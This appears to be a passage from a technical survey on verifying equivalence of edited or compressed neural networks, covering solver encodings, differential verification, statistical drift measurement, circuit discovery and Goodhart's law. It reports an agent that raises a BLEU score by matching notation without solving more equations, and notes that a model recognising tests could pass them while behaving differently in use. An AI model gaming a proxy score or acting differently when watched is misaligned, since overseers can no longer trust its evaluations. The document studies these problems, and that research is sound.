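(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

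To compare two networks, an engineer encodes both for a solver, using the same input variables, and requires their outputs to differ by at least ε. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, an input on which the outputs differ by that much. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the networks are ε-equivalent on the chosen inputs.

For the example network, the requirement might be *f* − *g* ≥ 0.11 with *x* ≤ 3. If the pruned unit is off, the difference is 0, which is too small. If it is on, 0.1*x* − 0.2 ≥ 0.11 requires *x* ≥ 3.1, which is outside the input range. Both cases fail, so the difference is always below 0.11. With 0.09 in place of 0.11, the solver could return *x* = 2.95 as a counterexample.

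MILPEquiv, an earlier tool that uses a version of this encoding, ran out of time after three hours on three of Teuber and colleagues' four aircraft benchmarks. Path enumeration solved all four in 85 to 327 seconds each. On the digit networks, which have 64 inputs instead of 5, MILPEquiv was faster in four of the five cases. Path enumeration was much better at finding disagreements. Given 900 regions that each contained a known disagreement and a two-minute limit, it found a disagreement in 890 of the regions, while the better version of MILPEquiv found one in 315 of them.

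Both approaches can take exponential time, and this is probably unavoidable. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. In such problems a counterexample is quick to check, but there is no known method that can always show quickly that none exists, and most computer scientists believe no such method is possible. Deciding whether any input makes a single network's output meet certain conditions was already known to be hard. The proof builds a second network whose output differs from the first one's by ε or more only where those conditions hold, so a quick method for comparing two networks would also solve this problem.

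### Bounding the difference directly

The hardness result covers arbitrary pairs of networks, but an edited network usually has nearly the same weights as the original. Differential verification uses this similarity by tracking the difference between the two networks layer by layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that does this.

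VeryDiff describes sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of terms, each of which is a fixed amount multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. Suppose that *x* lies between −1 and 1, so that *x* = *e* for one such coefficient *e*. The original unit computes ReLU(*x*) and the edited unit computes ReLU(0.9*x*). The true difference is never more than 0.1. Since each unit may be on or off, a zonotope can only enclose its output in a band, with a new coefficient for the approximation error:

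ReLU(x) becomes 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25a

ReLU(0.9x) becomes 0.45e + 0.225 + 0.225b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.05*e* + 0.025 + 0.25*a* − 0.225*b*, which can be as large as 0.55. This bound is more than five times too large because *a* and *b* vary independently, so the two approximation errors add up.

VeryDiff keeps a third zonotope for the difference. Before the ReLU, the difference is *x* − 0.9*x* = 0.1*e*. Applying ReLU to two numbers can shrink the gap between them but can't widen or reverse it, so afterwards the difference lies between 0 and 0.1*e*. The band 0.05*e* + 0.05*d*, with *d* as the new coefficient, covers all these possibilities and never exceeds 0.1, the true maximum.

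Linear layers need no approximation. If the original layer multiplies its input *x* by *W*₁ and the edited layer multiplies its input *y* by *W*₂, then

W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds whatever the edit changed in this layer. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again on each half.

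On the aircraft networks, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast on problems that both tools solved. On pruned digit classifiers, it proved equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 compared with 62). It might therefore be better to run α,β-CROWN first in a search where most candidates are expected to fail.

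The advantage of differential methods shrinks as the weights move apart. In the 2021 experiments, an older differential tool quickly verified networks whose weights differed from the original by about 0.0001 on average. When retraining had moved the weights by about 0.5, the tool was slower than path enumeration and ran out of time on strict values of ε. After many accepted edits, a model is therefore harder to verify against the original than against its immediate predecessor. But verifying only against the predecessor lets the tolerances add up, just as they do under a step-by-step limit on perplexity. Top-1 equivalence avoids this problem because if every edit preserves the top answer on a region, the whole series does too.

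### A guarantee for confident answers

Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding top-1 equivalence, meaning that two models always give the same top answer, is also coNP-complete. They found that tracking the difference between the models made it slower to verify. The original model's top answer may lead by an arbitrarily small margin, so a bound on how far the scores move can rule out a change in the top answer only if it shows that the scores don't move against that answer at all.

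Their solution is to promise less. Two networks are δ-top-1 equivalent if they give the same top answer on every input for which the original network's confidence is at least δ. A network's confidence is the probability that it gives its top answer, which it computes from the scores with the softmax function. If answer *i* has a probability of at least δ, all the other answers together have at most 1 − δ, so no single competitor *j* can have more than that. The scores must therefore satisfy

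zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln( δ / (1 − δ) )

For a confidence of 90%, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the verifier can show that no score moves by as much as half that, about 1.1, anywhere in the region, no confident answer can change. With ten possible answers, the condition on the lead also admits some inputs on which the confidence is only 50%. Including these inputs can make a proof fail unnecessarily, but any proof that succeeds is still valid.

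Teuber and colleagues tested this on pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, where classification has to be very fast. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases both solved, VeryDiff was more than 300 times faster at the median. The proofs covered whole ranges of normalised measurements, whereas earlier proofs had mostly covered small neighbourhoods around individual data points.

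The guarantee leaves out inputs on which the original network has low confidence, where an edit is most likely to change the answer. A proof for δ = 0.99 may also cover almost no inputs if the original's confidence rarely reaches 99%. In three of the ten particle networks for which α,β-CROWN proved anything, neither tool proved the guarantee for a threshold below 99.99999%.

### A verifier as the acceptance rule

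A search program can use a verifier to decide which edits to keep. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, built such a loop for quantization, where the program has to choose how many bits to use for each layer's weights:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest total number of bits at which the quantized network gives the same top answers as the original on a stored list of inputs.
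2. A verifier checks whether the top answers also match throughout certain regions of the input space.
3. If they do, the program accepts the network and stops.
4. If they don't, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the program adds to the stored list before it returns to step 1.

Each failure becomes a test that all later candidates must pass. In an ordinary loop, if a candidate breaks something outside the calibration data, the failure goes undetected and the next candidate can repeat it.

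The experiments provide little evidence about the value of this feedback. In every completed run, the first candidate passed, so the program never used a counterexample. The networks were also small: the aircraft networks, two digit classifiers with at most 35 units, and a few even smaller ones for classifying flowers and seeds. The verifier ran out of time when all 784 pixels of a digit image could vary. It succeeded only when Matos and colleagues let at most ten pixels vary.

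Matos and colleagues describe the technique as guaranteeing that quantization doesn't change the network's output. Their proofs were valid, but they only covered regions around one sample input for each possible answer. One flower classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% after a verified quantization, and one digit classifier's fell from 92.0% to 86.7%, so some of the top answers must have changed.

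### Reusing a proof after compression

Verifying every candidate from scratch is slow. Because successive candidates in a search are much alike, Li and Li reuse work from one proof in the next. Their program proves a property of a single network, for example that it classifies every image close to a certain picture of a 7 as a 7. It looks for a violation under different combinations of units being on or off, and shows that each combination leads to a contradiction. It then reduces each contradiction to a minimal unsat core, a contradictory set of on-off assumptions that becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. A contradiction that involves 50 units may depend on the settings of only two, and every other combination with those two settings can then be ruled out.

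After compression, the program first checks whether the old cores are still contradictory with the new weights, and it can skip the part of the search covered by each one that is. When Li and Li quantized the aircraft networks, at least 95% of the old cores still held in about 94% of cases, and verification was on average 14 times as fast as with their own basic solver. When they removed a fifth of the connections from small digit classifiers, the average speedup was 9 times. However, in about a sixth of those cases no more than 20% of the cores still held, and on three of these problems the old proof made verification much slower.

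This proves that a property has survived, which is weaker than proving equivalence. The original and compressed networks may both classify every image near that 7 correctly and still classify other images differently. When an edit is meant to change some behaviour, the weaker guarantee may be more useful, because the engineer can choose properties outside the target behaviour and leave the target behaviour free to change.

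### The distance to language models

None of these studies applies its tool to a language model. The largest networks in *CEG4N* and *MUC-G4* have 300 ReLU units, while even Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 800 million weights. Pruning can make networks easier to verify. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, found that the tools of the time mostly couldn't verify networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes, but that some tools could verify all of them after enough neurons had been removed. This helps only a little with proving equivalence, because the proof has to handle the original network as well as the pruned one.

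Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the model doesn't divide into linear regions, and a verifier would have to rely on approximate bounds throughout. It is also hard to choose which region of inputs to verify. A small neighbourhood around one prompt's numerical representation contains almost no other prompts, and there are too many prompts to check individually, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. In practice, people who edit language models have to rely on testing samples of prompts.

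### Finding no difference

The usual way to compare two models on a sample is to test whether their scores differ significantly. This can show that an edit changed something, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that the edit changed nothing, because that result is likely whenever the sample is small enough. Suppose the original model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly and the edited model answers 36 of another 50. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 9 percentage points to a loss of about 25. With only five questions, a significant result would be almost impossible even if the edit had done serious damage.

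In an equivalence test, the burden of proof is on the claim that the two models behave the same. The engineer chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin of zero. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for losses and one for gains, each with a 5% chance of error. A small sample gives a wide interval, so it leads to "equivalence not shown" instead of "no difference".

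The margin applies only to the quantity the engineer measured. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and 100 flips, the change in accuracy is 0 with a standard error of 1 point, so the 90% interval is about ±1.6 points. The models pass an equivalence test for accuracy with a margin of 2 points, even though 10% of the answers flipped. To make a claim about individual answers, the engineer has to count flips.

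If a test of *n* independent inputs finds no flips, the true flip rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%, and since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3,

p ≈ 3 / n

If two models give the same answer on all 3,000 randomly sampled inputs, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 in every million, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). A single changed answer in the sample would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million samples with no changed answers.

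The rule assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the population that matters, and that the search didn't use them to choose the edit. For the example network, 3,000 tests between 0 and 2 would give a limit of 0.1% for inputs in that range, but no limit for inputs near 3. Even a correct limit only bounds the average flip rate over ordinary use, so someone who finds the inputs that flip and sends only those will see a flip rate of 100%.

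### An instrument for measuring drift

When a language model samples its words, some answers change between runs even if nobody has edited the model. To tell whether an edit changed the model's behaviour, an engineer therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the measurement varies for an unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts from this noise floor. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down, and "drift" for any change in them.

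The instrument has three sets of questions. The first tests whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require, the second whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, in six paraphrases, and the third has 35 questions with no paraphrases. A separate language model classifies every reply as aligned or not. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned replies.

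Each model answers every question twice under the same conditions, so any difference between the two rounds is noise. Across 40 models and configurations, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as often as chance would predict. The classifier added little of this noise, since it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same replies again. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies, so adding questions would improve precision far more than improving the classifier.

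Running the same unmodified model on different server instances also changed the reading by up to about 3 points. This difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Even so, an engineer who tests the original model on one server instance and the edited model on another can't be sure that a 3-point change comes from the edit.

Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this is about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, because nearly all its replies are then aligned and vary little. It is 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off and in Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. For harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points.

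To check that the instrument detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with copies trained only on correct advice. This is ordinary gradient training, but the instrument works for any two versions of a model, including one edited by a search. Some of the results for self-interest in Qwen3.5-9B were:

| Harmful share of training data | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
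|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When the instrument finds no drift, it gives a bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the model trained on 75% harmful advice, with reasoning on, the bound is ±3 points. This is a much stronger result than "no significant difference", but it doesn't include variation between servers, and Kaplan calculated the bounds after the experiments without fixing a margin in advance. For the model trained on 25% harmful advice, with reasoning off, the instrument found no significant drift but couldn't rule out a drift of 5 points.

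The 75% row shows that a good bound may not hold outside the tested conditions. With reasoning on, the model stays within 3 points of its reference, but with reasoning off, the same weights are 30 points less aligned. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a tested model could realistically end up running in an untested condition. Just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid about four-fifths of the drift at this level. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model wasn't reaching misaligned conclusions in its reasoning and then covering them up.

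A combined score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of disposition, the overall share of aligned replies fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the share for self-interest fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the dispositions that had moved most, and the share fell by 12 points on the new self-interest questions. The first figure may be too high because self-interest was selected for its large change.

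The instrument can't measure rare behaviour, because distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and paraphrases of one question aren't independent. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three. If the same applied to a count of flips, 3,000 replies without a flip would give only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the flip rate from the rule of three would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

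One of Kaplan's own null results needs the same caution. With 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt, the unmodified Qwen model gave no harmful answers to the 194 new medical questions it answered. By the rule of three, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5%, or 2% if the classifier catches only 77% of harmful answers, as it did in a check. These limits don't apply to another 46 questions, on which the model ran out of tokens.

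Finally, the questions look like test questions. Two language models rated how likely each question was to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Within the self-interest set, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, which is some evidence that their resemblance to tests does not hide accidental changes. However, a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could stay within any margin on these questions and still change its behaviour in use.

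## Same outputs from a different mechanism

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A language model that completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" may be copying the ending from earlier in the sentence, or it may have learned the surname in training. If it can do both, a pruning program could remove either ability without changing this answer. Other prompts would expose the difference:

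| Prompt | Copying and memory | Copying only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous surname, already in the prompt | completes it | completes it | completes it |
| Invented surname, already in the prompt | completes it | completes it | fails |
| Famous surname, new to the prompt | completes it | fails | completes it |

If every test prompt were of the first kind, all three models would get the same score.

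Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field use the word "circuit" for the part of a network that performs a particular task. They often look for circuits by greedy pruning, cutting whatever the task doesn't seem to need, and then study what is left. They prune to explain a model rather than to shrink it, but their results show how greedy pruning can affect a mechanism.

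### ACDC step by step

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this pruning in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a program called ACDC. It treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (the blocks that process each token separately). A connection runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 connections.

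The user supplies prompts on which the model performs the task, and corrupted versions on which it has no reason to give the same answer, for example because the names are different. ACDC runs the corrupted prompts first and stores the output of every node. Cutting a connection then means feeding the receiving node the stored value instead of the current one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node as

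input = Σ [ i·z + (1 − i)·z′ ]

The sum runs over the connections into the node. For each one, *z* is the sender's current output, *z′* is its stored output from the corrupted prompt, and *i* is 1 if the connection is intact and 0 if it is cut.

The search works backwards from the output:

1. Start with every connection intact, at the output node.
2. Cut one connection into this node and run the task prompts.
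3. Keep the cut if KL divergence from the original model rises by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise restore the connection.
4. Try the node's other incoming connections in the same way, then move to the next node back.

If *G* is the original model, *H* the current graph and *H*_new the graph with one more cut, the acceptance rule is

D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ

Once ACDC has cut every connection out of a node, the node can't affect the output. Cutting the connections into it then doesn't change the output either, so ACDC removes whole branches. In one run on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

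The rule limits how much each cut can raise the divergence but not the total rise, like the step-by-step limit on perplexity that Kodathala and Vunnam used. In one experiment, a small model predicted the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. With a threshold of 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 of the model's 1,377 connections, and the total divergence reached 0.33, which is 66 times the threshold.

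### Which path survives

The surname example shows how the order of cuts can matter. Let *c* be 1 if the copying path finds an ending and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* be the same for the memory path. The output node computes

1 − ReLU(1 − c − m)

which is 1 if either path finds an ending. Suppose that the model then gives the right token a probability of 90%, and that it otherwise splits its probability equally between two tokens. A third connection, from a node that tracks punctuation, contributes very little. The threshold is 0.05.

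| Connection cut | Probability of the right token | KL divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 90% | 0 | keep the cut |
| Memory | 50% | 0.368 | restore |
| Punctuation | 87% | 0.004 | keep the cut |

ACDC ends with the memory path alone. If it visited memory before copying, it would end with the copying path alone. The two circuits give the same probabilities on this prompt, and only the visiting order determines which one the researcher sees. Greedy pruning removes a useful part here because another part can produce the same output on this prompt, whereas in the earlier example of two cancelling weights it kept two useless parts.

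Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this kind of backup, and ACDC cut the first input it visited and kept the other. On real tasks, they normally had ACDC visit later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. They report that the order affected the results on one task, in which a two-layer model completed repeated sequences and visiting lower-numbered heads first gave better circuits.

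One possible remedy is to try several orders. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) looked for the components that make a transformer follow the Doppler law, which ties the frequency shift to the speed towards or away from the radar. The transformer predicts radar signals from recordings of a moving person. Their program adds components greedily, prunes the result in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit. They don't report how much the eight results differed, so we can't tell how much the extra orders helped. They wouldn't help in the surname example, because both orders end with one path and choosing by size can't decide between them.

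Another remedy is to stop selecting connections greedily. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried this in a public competition on circuit discovery. Unlike ACDC, their method scores every connection before choosing a set. The usual greedy choice starts at the output and keeps adding high-scoring connections that feed the nodes already selected. They instead used integer linear programming to maximise the total score of at most *k* connections while ensuring that every selected node has both an input and an output.

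On its own, the exact method beat greedy selection in only 5 of 12 comparisons on validation data. Combined with rules for filtering or balancing the scores, it won 8 of 12 on test data. Nikankin and colleagues call the gains modest. In early trials, the exact method reached much higher total scores than greedy selection, but its circuits were not much more faithful to the model. The researchers suspect that the scores differ from the connections' true importance. In GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of the scores changed sign when the researchers resampled the data.

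Scoring each connection separately can mislead when there are backup paths. Cutting either surname path alone has no effect, so a score based on single cuts gives both paths zero. The actual scores came from a subtler method by Hanna and colleagues, which averages the slope of the loss over blends of the corrupted and normal inputs. As *c* and *m* rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until both reach one half and then stays flat, so each path would get half the credit. A program with room for two connections could then keep both, but with room for only one, the choice between them would still be arbitrary.

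### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when only the circuit's connections carry normal values and all the others carry corrupted ones. It is necessary if the model fails when the circuit carries corrupted values and everything else is normal. Minimality can mean the share of connections that the circuit contains, or more strictly that it has no part to spare. A further measure, faithfulness, is how closely the circuit matches the original model. It can be a KL divergence, or the normalised score that Hanna and colleagues use:

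faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on corrupted prompts) / (full model's score − score on corrupted prompts)

A value of 1 means that the circuit does the task exactly as well as the full model. A value above 1, like one below it, means that the circuit's performance differs from the full model's.

If the two surname paths feed the output directly, the tests give different verdicts:

| Circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Has a path to spare |
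|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | yes | no | no |
| Memory | yes | no | no |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |

Either path alone is sufficient but not necessary, because the other path still supplies the answer when the first is corrupted. The two together are necessary, but either could be removed without loss on the tested prompt. If "minimal" means that no path can be removed without loss, no circuit passes all three tests. Chen and colleagues instead call a circuit minimal if removing any component would make it fail either sufficiency or necessity, so the pair is the right answer. However, their program searches on sufficiency alone and checks necessity afterwards. In this example it would stop at one path, and the later check would reveal the mistake. All the circuits they found in the radar model passed the check.

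The necessity test is easier to pass when the paths merge before the output, because the last connection then carries both signals. Any circuit that includes this connection is necessary, whichever path the circuit keeps. The connection alone is necessary but not sufficient.

The Python task provides real circuits that are very small but not sufficient. The last column gives the average lead of the right variable name over wrong ones.

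| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The two smallest circuits both favour the wrong names, even though they share most of their attention heads, which could be mistaken for confirmation that both are right. Hanna and colleagues conclude more generally that overlap between circuits is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

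### Many circuits for one task

If different circuits can pass the same tests, a difference between two circuits doesn't prove that the model has two mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the word that followed them. The team ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran each extraction on three different sets of words, which gave 75 circuits.

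In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested these circuits on each other's data, accuracy hardly changed. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which might mean that the model treats rare and common words differently. To check, they took the connections that ACDC had selected in only one band and added them to a core shared by all five conditions. The added connections helped 81% to 97% as much on other bands as on their own band.

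The circuits also shared a working core. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The smaller set found in all five was necessary, but it was not sufficient in the largest model, where it kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The team concludes that the model has redundant routes for one computation, and that small differences in the data determine which of them greedy pruning keeps.

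The circuits were equivalent on average but still differed in some ways. The largest model was at least 92.9% accurate on every band. Circuits extracted from it using the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while those from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. This is probably because the circuits from rare words were larger and contained most of the other circuits. The asymmetry didn't appear in a second task, in which the models chose between "is" and "are".

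A sufficiency score also depends on how the experimenter runs the test. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any node in the circuit, including those the search cut. In the largest Pythia model, this raises the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions from 12% to about 97%. Replacing the cut signals with zeros, instead of values from corrupted prompts, lowered accuracy to near chance in the three largest models. Deleting a head is equivalent to setting its output to zero, so a circuit that passes the usual test may not work as a pruned model.

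### Whether the mechanism matters

There is a strong case for judging a deployed model by its outputs alone, because users receive nothing else. If two models give the same output on every input that will occur, a difference inside them can't help or harm anyone, so a proof of equivalence over those inputs would make an account of the mechanism unnecessary. Such accounts are less stable than output tests, since the circuit that ACDC returns can change with the threshold, the corrupted prompts, the visiting order and the sample. Circuit researchers themselves judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's outputs.

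Examining a model's mechanism helps predict how it will behave on inputs that nobody tested. Someone who knows that a pruned model has kept only the memory path can predict that it will fail on invented surnames, which a perfect score on famous surnames would not reveal.

Among these experiments, the best support for this comes from a control that Bayat Makou and colleagues built to check that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, and the first token of each prompt showed which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to recall a fixed pairing from training. In six models, disabling the attention heads beyond the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. ACDC's circuits for each rule were 99.9% accurate on new prompts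 of the same kind, but only 57.7% accurate on prompts for the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. These failures were predictable from the mechanisms. However, the team had designed the two rules, and anyone who tested the circuits on both kinds of prompt would have found the failures without knowing the mechanisms.

Results from models that nobody designed to have two mechanisms are weaker. The radar model, trained on people walking in fixed directions, also worked on random walks. That fits the idea that it had learned the Doppler law, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with an equally accurate model that hadn't. Their main circuit kept half the components and 91% of the full model's agreement with the law. But when they reversed the direction of motion, the circuit stopped following the law at lower speeds than the full model did. They suggest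 that components outside the circuit handle the change of direction, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sun, which found that the stability of a circuit across inputs predicts how well a model generalises. This is closer to the claim at issue, although the unstable circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' own experiments worked equally well on each other's data. None of these experiments used a pruned model's mechanism to predict its failures on new inputs and compared that prediction with one based on its test scores. Until someone does, an account of the mechanism is most useful for choosing what to test. An engineer who suspects that a model has both a copying path and a memory path can write prompts on which the two would produce different outputs, then check which path survived.

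During a search, the mechanism matters even if the inputs never change, because it affects what the next edit will do. In the original surname model, cutting the memory path is harmless. Once the copying path has been removed, the same cut destroys the answer, even though both models gave identical outputs before it. Real language models also have backups. Researchers have found attention heads that contribute more when others stop working. If a program removes these backup heads, its score may not change until it also cuts the part they were backing up.

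## When the score rises and the function does not

The third premise in the argument for trusting an edited model is that the score tracks the function people want. Even an exact score can fail to do this, because it usually measures a proxy. For example, someone who wants a model to solve equations may score how closely its answers resemble reference answers, because a program can compute that quickly. Models that solve more equations may well score higher, but an edit can also increase the resemblance without helping the model solve equations, and the search will keep that edit.

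### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that can cause this.

The mildest cause is noise, meaning anything that moves the score without moving the goal, even if the program measures it exactly. If a grader accepts "3.5" and rejects "7/2", some edits will score well only because they make the model write decimals. Suppose score and usefulness follow a joint normal distribution across candidate edits, with a correlation of 0.8. The top 1% by score average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the score, but only 0.8 × 2.67, or 2.13, on usefulness. These edits are still useful, though less so than their scores suggest. Within that top 1%,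 the correlation also falls to about 0.38, so a score that separates good edits from bad ones may be little help in choosing among the good ones.

A search can also reach an extreme region where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. Language models with lower perplexity usually do better in exams, but among Su and colleagues' heavily pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with lower perplexity did worse.

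Sometimes the score has no causal influence on the goal. A language model might give short answers mostly to questions it finds easy, so its short answers are more often right. An edit that shortened every answer would improve a score that rewards short answers without making any answer more likely to be right.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe adversaries who manipulate a measure for their own purposes. This rarely applies to an editing program, which only optimizes the score, but a language-model agent that figures out how the scorer works can have much the same effect.

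### A better score for the same solutions

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues used an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's task was to solve differential equations. The agent's criterion was BLEU, a measure of textual overlap first used for machine translation, which the researchers knew was an imperfect stand-in for success at this task.

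BLEU splits the answer and the reference into symbols. For each *n* from 1 to 4, *pₙ* is the share of the answer's sequences of *n* symbols that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The factor *BP* penalises answers that are shorter than the reference. For the equation *y*′ = 6*x* + 5, the solution is 3*x*² + 5*x* + *C*. In LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use for typesetting, the exponent can stand with or without braces, and both versions look the same on the page. They don't get the same score:

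| Answer | Correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `3x^{2}+5x+C` (the reference) | yes | 1.00 |
| `3x^2+5x+C` | yes | 0.49 |
| `3x^{2}+4x+C` | no | 0.70 |

The wrong answer scores higher than a right one because it has the braces. In the experiment, a computer algebra program printed the reference answers for two of the three types of equation and always used braces, which the model often left out.

To measure correctness separately, Koltcov and colleagues substituted each answer into its equation at five points. The agent never received the results of this check. It could test up to 50 edits on 150 development problems and change up to 131,072 weights, with the aim of raising BLEU on second-order equations without lowering it on the other two types, polynomial and separable equations. In three independent runs, it worked out each time that BLEU depended on notation, and it needed only two or three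 tests per run. One run changed 64 columns in two layers, and another changed just two rows of the matrix that turns the model's internal state into words. On 248 test problems that the agent had not seen, the edited models scored as follows:

| Model | BLEU, second-order | Correct, second-order | BLEU, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.456 | 81% | 0.356 |
| Run 1 | 0.601 | 76% | 0.632 |
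| Run 2 | 0.589 | 82% | 0.887 |
| Run 3 | 0.566 | 83% | 0.890 |

BLEU on second-order equations rose by 24% to 32%, but the share of correct solutions didn't improve. A second held-out set of 450 problems showed the same pattern. After the second run's edit, 28 of the 50 polynomial answers in the development set matched the reference symbol for symbol.

These edits would pass the usual checks against luck. The gains carried over to two sets of new problems, and random edits of the same size in the same places changed second-order BLEU by at most about 0.007. Prompting did not achieve the same result. When Koltcov and colleagues asked the original model to use the reference style, it did not do so in any of the 119 second-order test answers, BLEU didn't rise, and the share of correct solutions fell to between 72% and 74%. A developer who needed that notation would have good reason to keep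 one of the edits, but would be wrong to take the higher BLEU to mean that the model had become better at solving equations.

Koltcov and colleagues also rescored the same model answers against rewritten references. In one held-out set, the references for separable equations were in a different style from those in the test set, and a pruned version of the model appeared to lose 0.059 BLEU against them. After the team rewrote these references in the usual style, keeping the mathematics the same, the loss was 0.003.

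### Pruning under the same score

The agent also pruned the original model, now with BLEU as a constraint. It had to remove as many MLP neurons as possible without letting BLEU fall by more than 0.01 on any type of equation. The three runs removed different shares of the neurons, and all met the constraint on the development problems.

| Neurons removed | BLEU, development | Correct, development | Correct, test | Correct, second held-out set |
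|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 88% | 81% | 84% |
| 22% | 0.457 | 72% | 68% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.452 | 84% | 76% | 79% |
| 12.5% | 0.463 | 86% | 79% | 90% |

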